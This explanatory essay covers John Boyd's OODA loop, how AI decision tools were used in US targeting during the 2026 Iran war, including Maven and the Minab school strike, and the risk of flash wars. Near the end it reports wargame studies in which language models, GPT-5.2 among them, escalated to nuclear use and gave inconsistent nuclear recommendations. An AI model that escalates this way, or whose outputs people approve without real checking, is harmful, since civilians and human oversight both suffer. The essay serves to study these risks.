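# John Boyd's OODA loop applied to AI: military decision speed and AI agents

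## What did John Boyd mean by the OODA loop?

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is an account of how people and organisations act against an opponent. It comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who became a theorist of war. Soldiers, business consultants and sports instructors have adopted it. Military writers argue that AI shortens the loop, while Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan use it to describe how attackers can corrupt an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools repeatedly and reads each result before choosing the next step. Judging either use requires knowing which of two versions of the loop is meant, because they differ on how important speed is.

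### From dogfights to briefing slides

Boyd flew F-86 Sabre jets in Korea briefly at the end of the war. According to Hankins (2018), he had no air-to-air kills and never fired his gun in combat, though press accounts sometimes wrongly call him an ace. His reputation rests on his later work. He taught tactics for six years at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School, wrote a manual on jet combat, and worked with the mathematician Tom Christie to develop a way of comparing fighters by how well they manoeuvre at different speeds and altitudes.

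Boyd retired in 1975. The idea behind the loop first took shape in his *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat* (1976), a briefing that grew out of a small NASA contract. Its key term was "fast transients". Until the late 1960s, as Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010) explains, designers had concentrated on fighters that could gain energy by flying higher and faster. Boyd wanted an aircraft that could also lose energy quickly and switch between the two. A pilot with an enemy on his tail could then brake so hard that the pursuer flew past, and regain speed in time to take advantage. On the next chart, Boyd extended the idea from aircraft to how adversaries perceive each other. He argued that whoever works at a faster tempo than his adversaries, or inside their time scales, will look ambiguous to them and so cause confusion and disorder.

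Boyd spent the following decade building this into "Patterns of Conflict", a briefing on military history from Sun Tzu to the blitzkrieg and guerrilla war, which grew from 90 minutes to more than four hours. He published almost nothing. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's collected briefings, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), had seen 19 different versions of them. So there is no definitive founding text for the loop. In the 319 slides Boyd made before his last briefing, "OODA loop" appears by itself on only five pages, according to Slightly East of New's *Influence strategies*, and none of the five defines it.

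Boyd drew the loop once, for "The Essence of Winning and Losing", a four-slide briefing dated June 1995 and revised in January 1996. His associate Chet Richards turned the pencil draft into a computer graphic. In *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (Slightly East of New, 2025), Richards recalls that he and Boyd argued mostly about which arrows inside the "orient" block should be solid, which should be dashed, and where they should point.

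The US Marine Corps adopted Boyd's ideas in its manual *Warfighting* at the end of the 1980s, before the drawing appeared. A footnote in the manual, quoted in Tom Kratman's *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, describes each side as observing, orienting, deciding and acting in turn, with a growing advantage for whichever side consistently finishes the cycle faster. The footnote also appears in the manual's later edition. Greenwood and Hoffman note in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* that Boyd's influence on doctrine extends beyond the Marines to the US armed forces in general.

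### The circle and the sketch

That footnote describes the popular version, which people usually draw as a circle of four steps. Each step waits for the one before it, every action requires a decision, and the obvious way to win is to complete the loop faster. Boyd's own allies did much to spread this version. William Lind, the civilian who promoted Boyd most loudly to the Marines, wrote in 1980 that victory goes to the side with the quicker cycle of "observation-decision-action". As Brown (2018) notes in *A New Conception of War*, Lind had left out orientation, which Boyd considered by far the most important step.

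The 1995 sketch keeps the four names but rearranges nearly everything else. In the labels printed in Air University's *Errata*, a corrected version of the drawing, observation takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and the effects of one's own earlier actions. All this feeds forward into orientation, where Boyd put five linked boxes: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", which means pulling ideas apart and recombining them. For example, a pilot sees a distant silhouette change. His training, his memory of other fights and the habits of his air force shape whether he thinks the enemy is running away or setting a trap.

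A path leads from orientation to decision, which Boyd also labelled "hypothesis", and then to action, which he labelled "test". On this view, a decision is a guess that a certain move will have a certain effect, and acting shows whether the guess was right. Both stages feed back into observation, as does information about the situation that the action has changed. This part of the sketch does resemble the circle. Richards calls it the learning loop, and he thinks that going round it faster than an opponent is usually an advantage, provided that each pass improves the picture of the situation.

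Boyd's diagram has two arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" that the circle leaves out. One runs from orientation straight to action, bypassing decision. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, argues that most actions in a fight should take this route, because people who have practised a repertoire together and see the situation alike do the right thing without an order. His extreme example is David Marquet, who reported commanding a nuclear submarine on operational missions while giving almost no explicit commands. People still have to select one action from many, and Richards concludes that they do this within orientation. He also names areas where people should not bypass the decision step, including nuclear weapons.

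The second arrow runs from orientation back to observation, because what people already believe governs where they look. Richards cites a video in which a person in a gorilla suit walks through a group passing a ball, and many viewers watching the ball never see the gorilla. In an organisation the effect reinforces itself, as people notice the evidence that fits their beliefs, become surer of those beliefs, and push doubters aside. Strategists call this "incestuous amplification", and it is very hard to detect from within because all the reports agree.

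### Getting inside an opponent's loop

Boyd constantly advised operating inside the opponent's OODA loop. He never defined that phrase either, but it fairly clearly means changing the situation so that the opponent keeps responding to an outdated or wrong picture of it.

In an invented dogfight with illustrative timings, Red is chasing Blue. Red needs three seconds to see a manoeuvre, make sense of it, choose a reply and get his aircraft moving. Blue changes direction every two seconds, breaking left at zero, turning right at two and diving at four. Red's answer to the left break takes effect at three seconds, when Blue has already been turning right for a second. His answer to the right turn takes effect at five, a second into the dive. Each of Red's moves would have been correct a moment earlier. After a few rounds of this, he may well stop trusting his own judgement, which is the effect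 Boyd wanted.

Now suppose that Red needs only one second for the whole cycle, while Blue is slower but deceptive. Blue rolls his wings to the left without turning. Red expects a left turn, and one second later he is pulling hard left. Two seconds after the roll, Blue turns right. Red's speed has taken him away from his target, whereas a slower pilot might have had time to recognise the feint. Red's quick reactions will help him again only once he notices that he has misread Blue.

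Boyd's slides support both halves of the example. "Patterns of Conflict" recommends acting "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity", so speed is only one of three recommendations, and an early slide proposes to "cloud or distort" what the adversary observes. One of Boyd's favourite cases was Field Marshal Erich von Manstein's counterstroke against the Red Army in the Second World War. Manstein gave up large stretches of territory until the Soviet forces were overconfident and overextended, then attacked. Richards concludes that a deception works only if the victim makes a decision, so the deceiver often wants him to decide quickly, while the false impression lasts. A side with a slower tempo can therefore be inside the loop of a faster one.

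Still, Boyd himself stressed speed, as the popularisers do. In 1987 he said that a faster tempo lets one "fold adversary back inside himself" until the adversary can no longer keep up. Richards comments that Boyd may have oversimplified a little.

### The case against the loop

*Science, Strategy and War* (Osinga, 2005) quotes the British officer Jim Storr, who argued in 2001 that there is no OODA loop and that the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle is "deeply flawed". A division, a formation of many thousands of soldiers, takes at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so its OODA loop should last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster than that. Storr's explanation was that armies observe, orient and act all the time, rather than waiting to observe until they have acted, and make decisions now and then. James Hasik,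 in his 2013 article *Beyond the Briefing*, also objected to the emphasis on speed and said the evidence was thin.

The evidence for the critics' case has grown stronger since. For years the Korean War was the main example used to support Boyd's theory. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could outclimb and out-accelerate the Sabre, yet Sabres had supposedly shot down ten MiGs for each loss. Boyd argued that the Sabre's pilot completed his loops faster because a bubble canopy let him see more and hydraulic controls let him change manoeuvre sooner. Stephen Robinson accepted the ten-to-one ratio in one of his books but has since retracted it. His *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* collects later estimates that range from about 8 to 1 down to barely better than even. Slower decision cycles also don't explain the loss of MiGs that crashed because a design flaw threw them into spins at very high speed, or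 of those that Sabres ambushed as they took off or landed.

Boyd gave a partial answer when the historian Roger Spiller sent him a critique that traced the loop to Korea. He wrote in the margin that it came from flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17, two prototype fighters of the 1970s. Brown reprints the note and accepts Boyd's account. But Korea was the most prominent example in a 1978 version of "Patterns of Conflict", and even a defender such as Beakley begins the story there in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*. Even if the idea came from the flight tests, Korea was the evidence that audiences saw, and if the lower estimates are right, most of the anomaly that the loop was supposed to explain disappears.

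Boyd's model came from air combat, where one pilot observes and decides, but an army has thousands of people who see different things and disagree about them. Greenwood and Hoffman, self-described admirers of Boyd, discuss doubts about whether the model works at the operational and strategic levels, where commanders plan campaigns and governments plan wars. Richards grants that in Boyd's scheme only individuals have orientations. He argues that a common outlook, built up by training and working together, lets many people act on roughly the same picture. Without one, he expects the group to be slow and quarrelsome.

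The main reply to Storr is that his criticism refutes the circular version of the loop but not Boyd's sketch. Osinga maintains that the popular reading, in which the faster cycle wins, is incomplete, and Richards adds that Boyd never put the circle into any of his works. This reply has considerable merit, because Storr's own description of a real division, with continuous observation and action but only occasional decisions, is close to what Boyd drew in 1995. But Richards admits that Boyd described the loop much as a circle when speaking, and Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* reports him still doing so in 1989, so hostile critics did not invent that version. The Marines printed it as doctrine. Armed Forces Journal reached a similar conclusion about a later dispute of this kind, finding that the two camps were discussing different loops and that American doctrine had mostly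 used the wrong one.

The richer version avoids the objection from Storr's arithmetic, but it is hard to say what would count against it. For Korea, one estimate in Robinson's survey gives the Sabres only 1.4 kills per loss against two elite Soviet divisions and about 9 against everyone else. That seems to show that training mattered more than decision cycles. A defender can answer that training is part of orientation, so the gap supports Boyd, but he could have said much the same of almost any result. Richards adds to the difficulty by writing that anyone who produces confusion and collapse in the enemy is operating inside the enemy's loop, however one draws it. If the enemy's collapse is how we identify that someone is inside the loop, it can't also be evidence that being inside the loop causes collapse.

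A test would need a measure of orientation that does not depend on who won. In a war game, umpires could stop the clock at intervals, ask each commander where the enemy is and what it intends, and compare the answers with the truth. If the side with the more accurate picture tended to win even when it decided more slowly, that would be some evidence for the sketch over the circle. If decision time predicted the winner and accuracy did not improve the prediction, the circle would look better than Boyd's defenders allow. The Australian Army Research Centre instead treats the loop as a metaphor whose strength is its simplicity, and warns against stretching it into an accurate model of war. That seems reasonable for now, though a metaphor cannot be used to estimate how much a faster decision helps.

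### A different loop: human in, on or out

Discussions of military AI use "loop" in a second sense. A human is *in* the loop when the machine must wait for a person to approve each action, *on* the loop when the machine acts by itself and a person can only supervise and stop it, and *out* of the loop when no one is involved once the system is running. With a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, the operator would respectively press a button for every shot, watch the gun and be ready to switch it off, or turn it on and leave.

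These phrases are about controlling a machine and are not part of Boyd's theory, which applies even to a rifle company with no computers. A person who approves whatever appears on the screen is in the loop by this definition, but adds nothing to what Boyd called orientation.

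## Does AI shorten military decisions, and does it push people out of them?

In March 2026, less than two weeks into the US war on Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI was helping American leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Cooper heads US Central Command, which runs the war. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he also promised that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Timing decisions can test the claim about speed, but the promise is harder to test because it depends on what people do with the time they have left.

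### From a loop to a straight line

Sam White, deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, thinks people are already losing their role in some of these decisions. White (2026) argues that armed forces are shrinking the OODA loop in three stages. First, software merges observing and orienting into near-instant recognition. The F-35 fighter, for example, combines its radar, cameras and data links into a single picture on the pilot's visor. Second, software forecasts what an enemy will do, such as where it will set up defensive positions several days from now. In the third stage, which White calls "predict-act", people only set the conditions in advance. The software then calculates one best action and a confidence score, and acts if the score passes a threshold.

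Suppose a commander sets the threshold at 95% and the scores are accurate. Of 1,000 objects that each score 95%, about 50 will be misidentified. The commander accepted those mistakes before seeing any of the objects.

Narrow versions of predict-act are older than today's AI. White's examples include Aegis and Phalanx, which defend ships, and Iron Dome, which defends Israel against rockets. These systems predict where an incoming missile will be and can fire at it automatically. The US Navy has had Phalanx since about 1980. A person can't react in the few seconds available, and the choice is simple enough to make in advance because an object diving at a warship at high speed is almost always a weapon. White gives less evidence for larger decisions. White mentions software that proposes plans with confidence levels, but names no system that carries out such a plan by itself.

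White also starts from the circular version of the loop, although Boyd's 1995 sketch already allowed for skipping the decision. A practised pilot who reacts without deliberating can still notice that something looks odd. White cites the psychologist Gary Klein for the finding that experienced leaders recognise a pattern and act on it instead of comparing options. A reader who replied beneath the article objected that, in Klein's account, such leaders also notice what is missing, imagine how a plan could fail and work out a story that explains the situation. Software can classify patterns without doing any of these things.

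### What the Air Force measured

The US Air Force has published some figures on the time saved in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas.

The DASH-2 experiment, in the summer of 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, six companies and one military team watched crews work without machine help and then built tools for them. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human crew took 16 minutes to generate three. A course of action is a proposed plan, such as which aircraft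 and weapon to send against which target.

Some of the machine's plans would not have worked. The general described one that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor but ignored the cloud that would blind it. He partly blamed the short preparation time, and expected to need a person to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The official account is more favorable, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people and that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. It also reports that two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At that rate, a person would have about 0.6 seconds to read each solution from one tool.

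DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British personnel and a wider range of problems. They had to plan an airstrike, reroute aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a drifting Navy vessel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's plans.

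Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. The networks and data were unclassified imitations of those the participants normally used. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company with the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so its software could read it. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

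The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical people, and it would have been fairer to compare the best tool with the best people. DASH-3 didn't properly retest the weakness that DASH-2 had exposed, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather and staff introduced its effects by hand. Still, tired people do face problems in war that they haven't trained for. The result is decent evidence that software can draft plans better than such people can, provided that someone has prepared the data. It is much weaker evidence that software can outperform experienced planners working in their own field.

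### How much of the cycle gets faster

Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an executable plan. In a hypothetical 60-minute cycle with 16 minutes of drafting, software that cut the drafting to eight seconds would shorten the cycle to just over 44 minutes. Drafting would be 120 times faster, but the whole cycle would be only about a quarter shorter. Even faster drafting could save at most another eight seconds.

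Checking reduces the saving further. If an officer spends one minute checking each of ten machine plans, the cycle takes 54 minutes and most of the saving is lost. At two minutes per plan, the new method is about four minutes slower than the old one.

Automating the other steps creates pressure to remove people, because human checking then takes up a larger share of the cycle. In the 54-minute cycle, the officer's ten minutes of checking are less than a fifth of the total. If engineers also automate the remaining steps, and all the steps other than checking then take five minutes altogether, the same ten minutes become two-thirds of the total. A commander who wants to go faster will then try to shorten the checking first. He can cut it from ten minutes to two and still keep a person in the loop.

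### Maven and the Iran campaign

The Iran war is the largest real case so far. US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, which gathers information and recommends options but leaves the formal decision to a person. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Central Command's version, built around Palantir's software, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. AI models find possible targets in satellite or drone images and put a yellow box around them. In the same program, a user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

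Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. That averages one target every 86 seconds across the whole force, but many people worked in parallel and had prepared many of the targets beforehand. For example, 63 people could review 1,000 targets for half an hour each in one eight-hour shift. The strike rate therefore doesn't measure how carefully people reviewed each target. The rate also fell later. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

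The best defence of Maven is that it frees time for judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project behind it, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If an analyst has 100 minutes for one target and software cuts the collecting from 97 minutes to ten, she can think about that target for 90 minutes instead of three. But she could also use the time to cover seven targets, still giving each one three minutes' thought.

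The limited evidence suggests that the US military has mostly chosen more targets and smaller staffs. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but it gives figures only for speed and staffing, not for errors. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, disagrees. He says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that the time for reviewing each one is "exceedingly small".

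In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue on more theoretical grounds that AI makes people matter more in war. They define prediction as using data to fill in missing information, and judgment as deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Software might predict that a missile will destroy a bridge, but someone still has to judge whether that is worth the danger to the families living beside it. As machines make prediction easier, they argue, good data and human judgment become more valuable. That seems right, but commanders may still not leave time for judgment, since organisations often neglect things that are valuable and hard to measure.

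The campaign gives only limited support to Cooper's claim about reacting faster than the enemy. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. But destroying launchers would reduce attacks that much whether the Americans had picked them in minutes or in months. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. O'Connor reported that in late November Iran was still striking US forces in the region and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks that leaders confused speed and scale with victory.

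### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and Klare at more than 170 people.

The evidence that the target data was out of date is strong. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the building had belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but between 2013 and 2016 it became separate, with its own fence, three public entrances and a painted sports field. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly drew up the strike coordinates from that listing without checking it. Intelligence officers are expected to verify old data from the agency with newer imagery or data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School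 in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but the military's systems did not share the note.

AI's part in the Iran school strike is still in dispute. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor in March, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the people who compile target lists. They said the base was a fixed site that planners would have selected well in advance, whereas the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Officials told the New York Times much the same that month.

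In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven, citing people who had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account: military records still mislabelled the site, Maven then included it among its recommended targets for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

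These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left the wrong label in the records, and Maven may then have passed it on to officers who trusted it because it came from Maven. The accounts disagree on whether Maven had any part in selecting this site. Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight, since they spoke later and had worked on the review, but they are anonymous. The review might settle the question, but as of November 26 the Pentagon had not released it. Its findings reached Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay since then to failures going back years, according to KEYT, a California television station. O'Connor writes that US officials cited by several outlets have given explanations for the strike that include outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

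Even if Bloomberg is right, the strike might have happened without Maven. In 1999, before Maven existed, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. But faster work and fewer specialists would have reduced the chance that someone would catch the mistake. More automation, though, might have caught it. Albergotti points out that an internet search would have turned up the school. Some targeting experts want software that compares every target with public maps and sends discrepancies to a person, which would take very little time.

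### Approval without judgment

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, but a person can formally approve a recommendation without judging it effectively. To judge it effectively, an officer needs enough time and independent information to spot a bad recommendation, and must be willing to reject it. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to secure control if AI also reduces the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

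Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly, makes the problem worse. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In a simulated flight task, participants given a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when their instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military identification task. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much. These experiments show that the danger is real, but neither tested trained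 targeting officers, so they don't establish how large it is in a command centre.

A machine can also shape a decision by affecting what people look at. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria during which Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander, who would not have been considering the vehicle without the software, called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim.

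Trusting machines less is not always the remedy. More trust would have helped in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending towards them.

James Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation, and that limiting AI to tactical decisions won't keep its effects tactical. The first claim predates current models and may not last, but the second doesn't depend on how capable the models are. At Minab, for example, an error about one building on a list of thousands led to a UN finding of a possible war crime.

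Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Militaries could also test reviewers beforehand by planting known errors in an exercise's target list, such as a school labelled as a barracks. They could then compare how many errors reviewers catch with two minutes per target and with twenty.

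## Could a race for faster decisions escalate a war?

The main danger for an army that shortens its checks to decide faster is that it will act on its own mistakes. If its opponent does the same, each side's machines may also react to the other side's mistakes. This could cause a flash war, in which fighting starts or escalates because opposing automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.

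### How it would happen

A commander who believes that a rival's weapons can fire within seconds may let software handle more of the response, for fear of losing his forces while his officers are still conferring. If the rival notices or suspects this, he may do the same. Both then have less time to discover that an alarm is false. Since neither side shows the other its software, nobody can test how the two systems interact before a crisis.

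The term appears in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015), which warned that malfunctioning autonomous weapons could spiral out of control as trading programs had in the stock market crash of May 2010. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a hypothetical military version in which two swarms of armed drones are close together during a political crisis. The software has a split second to respond to signs of attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. If it mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, the swarms could start shooting.

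White applies the idea to nuclear-armed states. In this scenario, a faulty sensor or planted data leads one side's AI to predict an attack with high confidence, and the system strikes first. That strike triggers the other side's automated response, and within seconds the two are fighting, before their leaders know there is a crisis. White gives no example of a nuclear force that works this way, but the scenario shows a risk in Boyd's advice to get inside an opponent's loop. If the opponent's weapons fire automatically, deception may provoke an attack instead of causing paralysis.

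### Two versions of the incentive

Whether rivals can avoid this race depends partly on what a country gains by automating alone. The payoffs below are invented. A's comes first, and higher numbers are better. "Slow" means people keep enough time to check, and "fast" means machines respond by themselves.

Illustration 1: automating pays whatever the rival does

| | B stays slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
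| A stays slow | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stays slow, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by staying slow. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by staying slow. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 if they had stayed slow. A promise from B to stay slow doesn't change A's choice, because A still does better by going fast even if it believes the promise.

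Illustration 2: restraint is best if the rival is trusted

| | B stays slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A stays slow | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A goes fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here a country that automates alone gets 3 instead of 4, perhaps because its machines might start a war by accident. A's only reason to go fast is fear that B will. If A thinks the probability that B stays slow is *p*, staying slow is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and going fast is worth 2 + *p*, so staying slow is better when *p* is above one half. An assurance that raises A's confidence that B will stay slow from 40% to 60% would change A's choice.

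In the first game, going fast is worth exactly one point more than going slow at every value of *p*, so no amount of trust makes going slow the better choice. That would take a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than one point for automating.

US officials have made statements that fit each game. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, followed the reasoning of the second game. He said that the US would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events outpaced human reactions, but might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate them. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, urged the military in early 2026 to "accelerate like hell", which sounds closer to the first game.

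Both games probably apply, but to different weapons. A country benefits from automating a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, whatever its enemy does. Automating a nuclear launch would gain the country little if its rival held back, and could lead to the country's own destruction. Armed drones fall somewhere in between. Altmann and Sauer point out that militaries have their own reason to be cautious, since an autonomous weapon that malfunctions could kill its own side's troops faster than anyone could stop it.

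### The 2010 Flash Crash

The usual evidence for flash wars is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010. In White's account, competing high-speed trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars in minutes, too fast for any human to intervene.

The official report, by the US market regulators SEC and CFTC, gave a more complicated account. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, summarises it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 study for the think tank CNAS. The crash began with one large automated sale that would normally have taken several hours. The program completed it in 20 minutes because nobody had set it to take account of price or time. High-speed trading algorithms then reacted to the sale, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes.

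Even this account is disputed. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a senior CFTC official said his conduct had helped create the conditions for the crash. Independent researchers have suggested a combination of causes. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse. The crash is therefore good evidence that competing programs can magnify a shock none of their owners wanted, but weaker evidence that people had no chance to intervene. The original sale lasted 20 minutes, and someone who understood what was happening might have stopped it.

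Markets also have automatic "circuit breakers", which armies lack. According to Altmann and Sauer, these suspended high-speed trading during the flash crash and prevented further falls. Regulators later extended such measures, and on one day in August 2015 the breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. No regulator can suspend a war for both sides at once, which is why Scharre argued in Foreign Policy (2018) that a flash war would be much worse than a flash crash.

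War does leave more time for judgment than trading, because weapons take longer to arrive than trades take to complete. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Petrov's judgment is a good example of what Boyd called orientation, and he had time for it because a ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. A system programmed to respond at once would not have given him that time.

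### Wargames and language models

The most direct evidence about speed comes from a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players fought a conventional conflict with AI and autonomous systems, and signalled resolve by choosing how much autonomy to give their own systems. The machines' speed led to unintended escalation. According to JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, the machines also did not respond to signals of de-escalation as well as people might.

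A player who hands control to machines to signal determination also gives up time to correct an error, which is worrying. But RAND called the study exploratory, and one game cannot show how the same crisis would have gone with slower machines.

Researchers have since run many more simulations with language models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a fixed final turn. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale was 900 in those games and 175 in games without a deadline. Tactical nuclear use starts at 450 on this scale, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

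That is evidence about deadlines, not about how fast machines decide. GPT-5.2 escalated when it was about to lose for good, and both sides always moved at the same time, so neither could gain by reacting sooner. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

The simulation also included accidents, which make it more like a flash war. Payne occasionally replaced a player's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less aggressive move and an accident escalated it.

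The design of a game may also explain much of the violence. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe models that kept finding ways out of a border crisis. Nuclear strikes began only when the analysts gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran only a few games. Unlike Payne, they also let the models write their own moves, so they can't say which difference between the two studies mattered.

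*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the best of these studies. It tested eight models on many variations of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but threatened it in 8% to 22% of answers. When asked the same crisis question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once might therefore get advice to threaten a nuclear strike that the same model might not repeat if asked again.

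Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results don't show whether models are more aggressive than people. More importantly for this question, all three studies measure willingness to escalate, not the effect of speed. To test the effect of speed, researchers could replay one crisis with the same players, giving them ten minutes to overrule each machine response in some games and ten seconds in others.

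### Reasons for doubt

Political leaders still make the largest decisions. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2018, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argued that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook the larger process in which militaries use force. It judged the real risk behind those fears to be low, but it measured risk by outcomes such as civilian deaths and friendly fire, so this judgment doesn't cover escalation.

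Armies and fleets also take days or weeks to move, so a clash between machines might end when the weapons nearby ran out. But leaders would then have to respond. A president who learns that a rival's drones have sunk two ships must decide whether the rival intended the attack, probably under public pressure to retaliate. This seems a more plausible route to a flash war than White's, since it requires only that machines start the fighting and that people misread it.

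Faster warning could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 15 minutes to confirm the launch. If AI cuts the confirmation to five minutes, leaders have 25 minutes to decide instead of 15. However, this benefit comes from speeding up observation, and a government loses it if it also automates its response.

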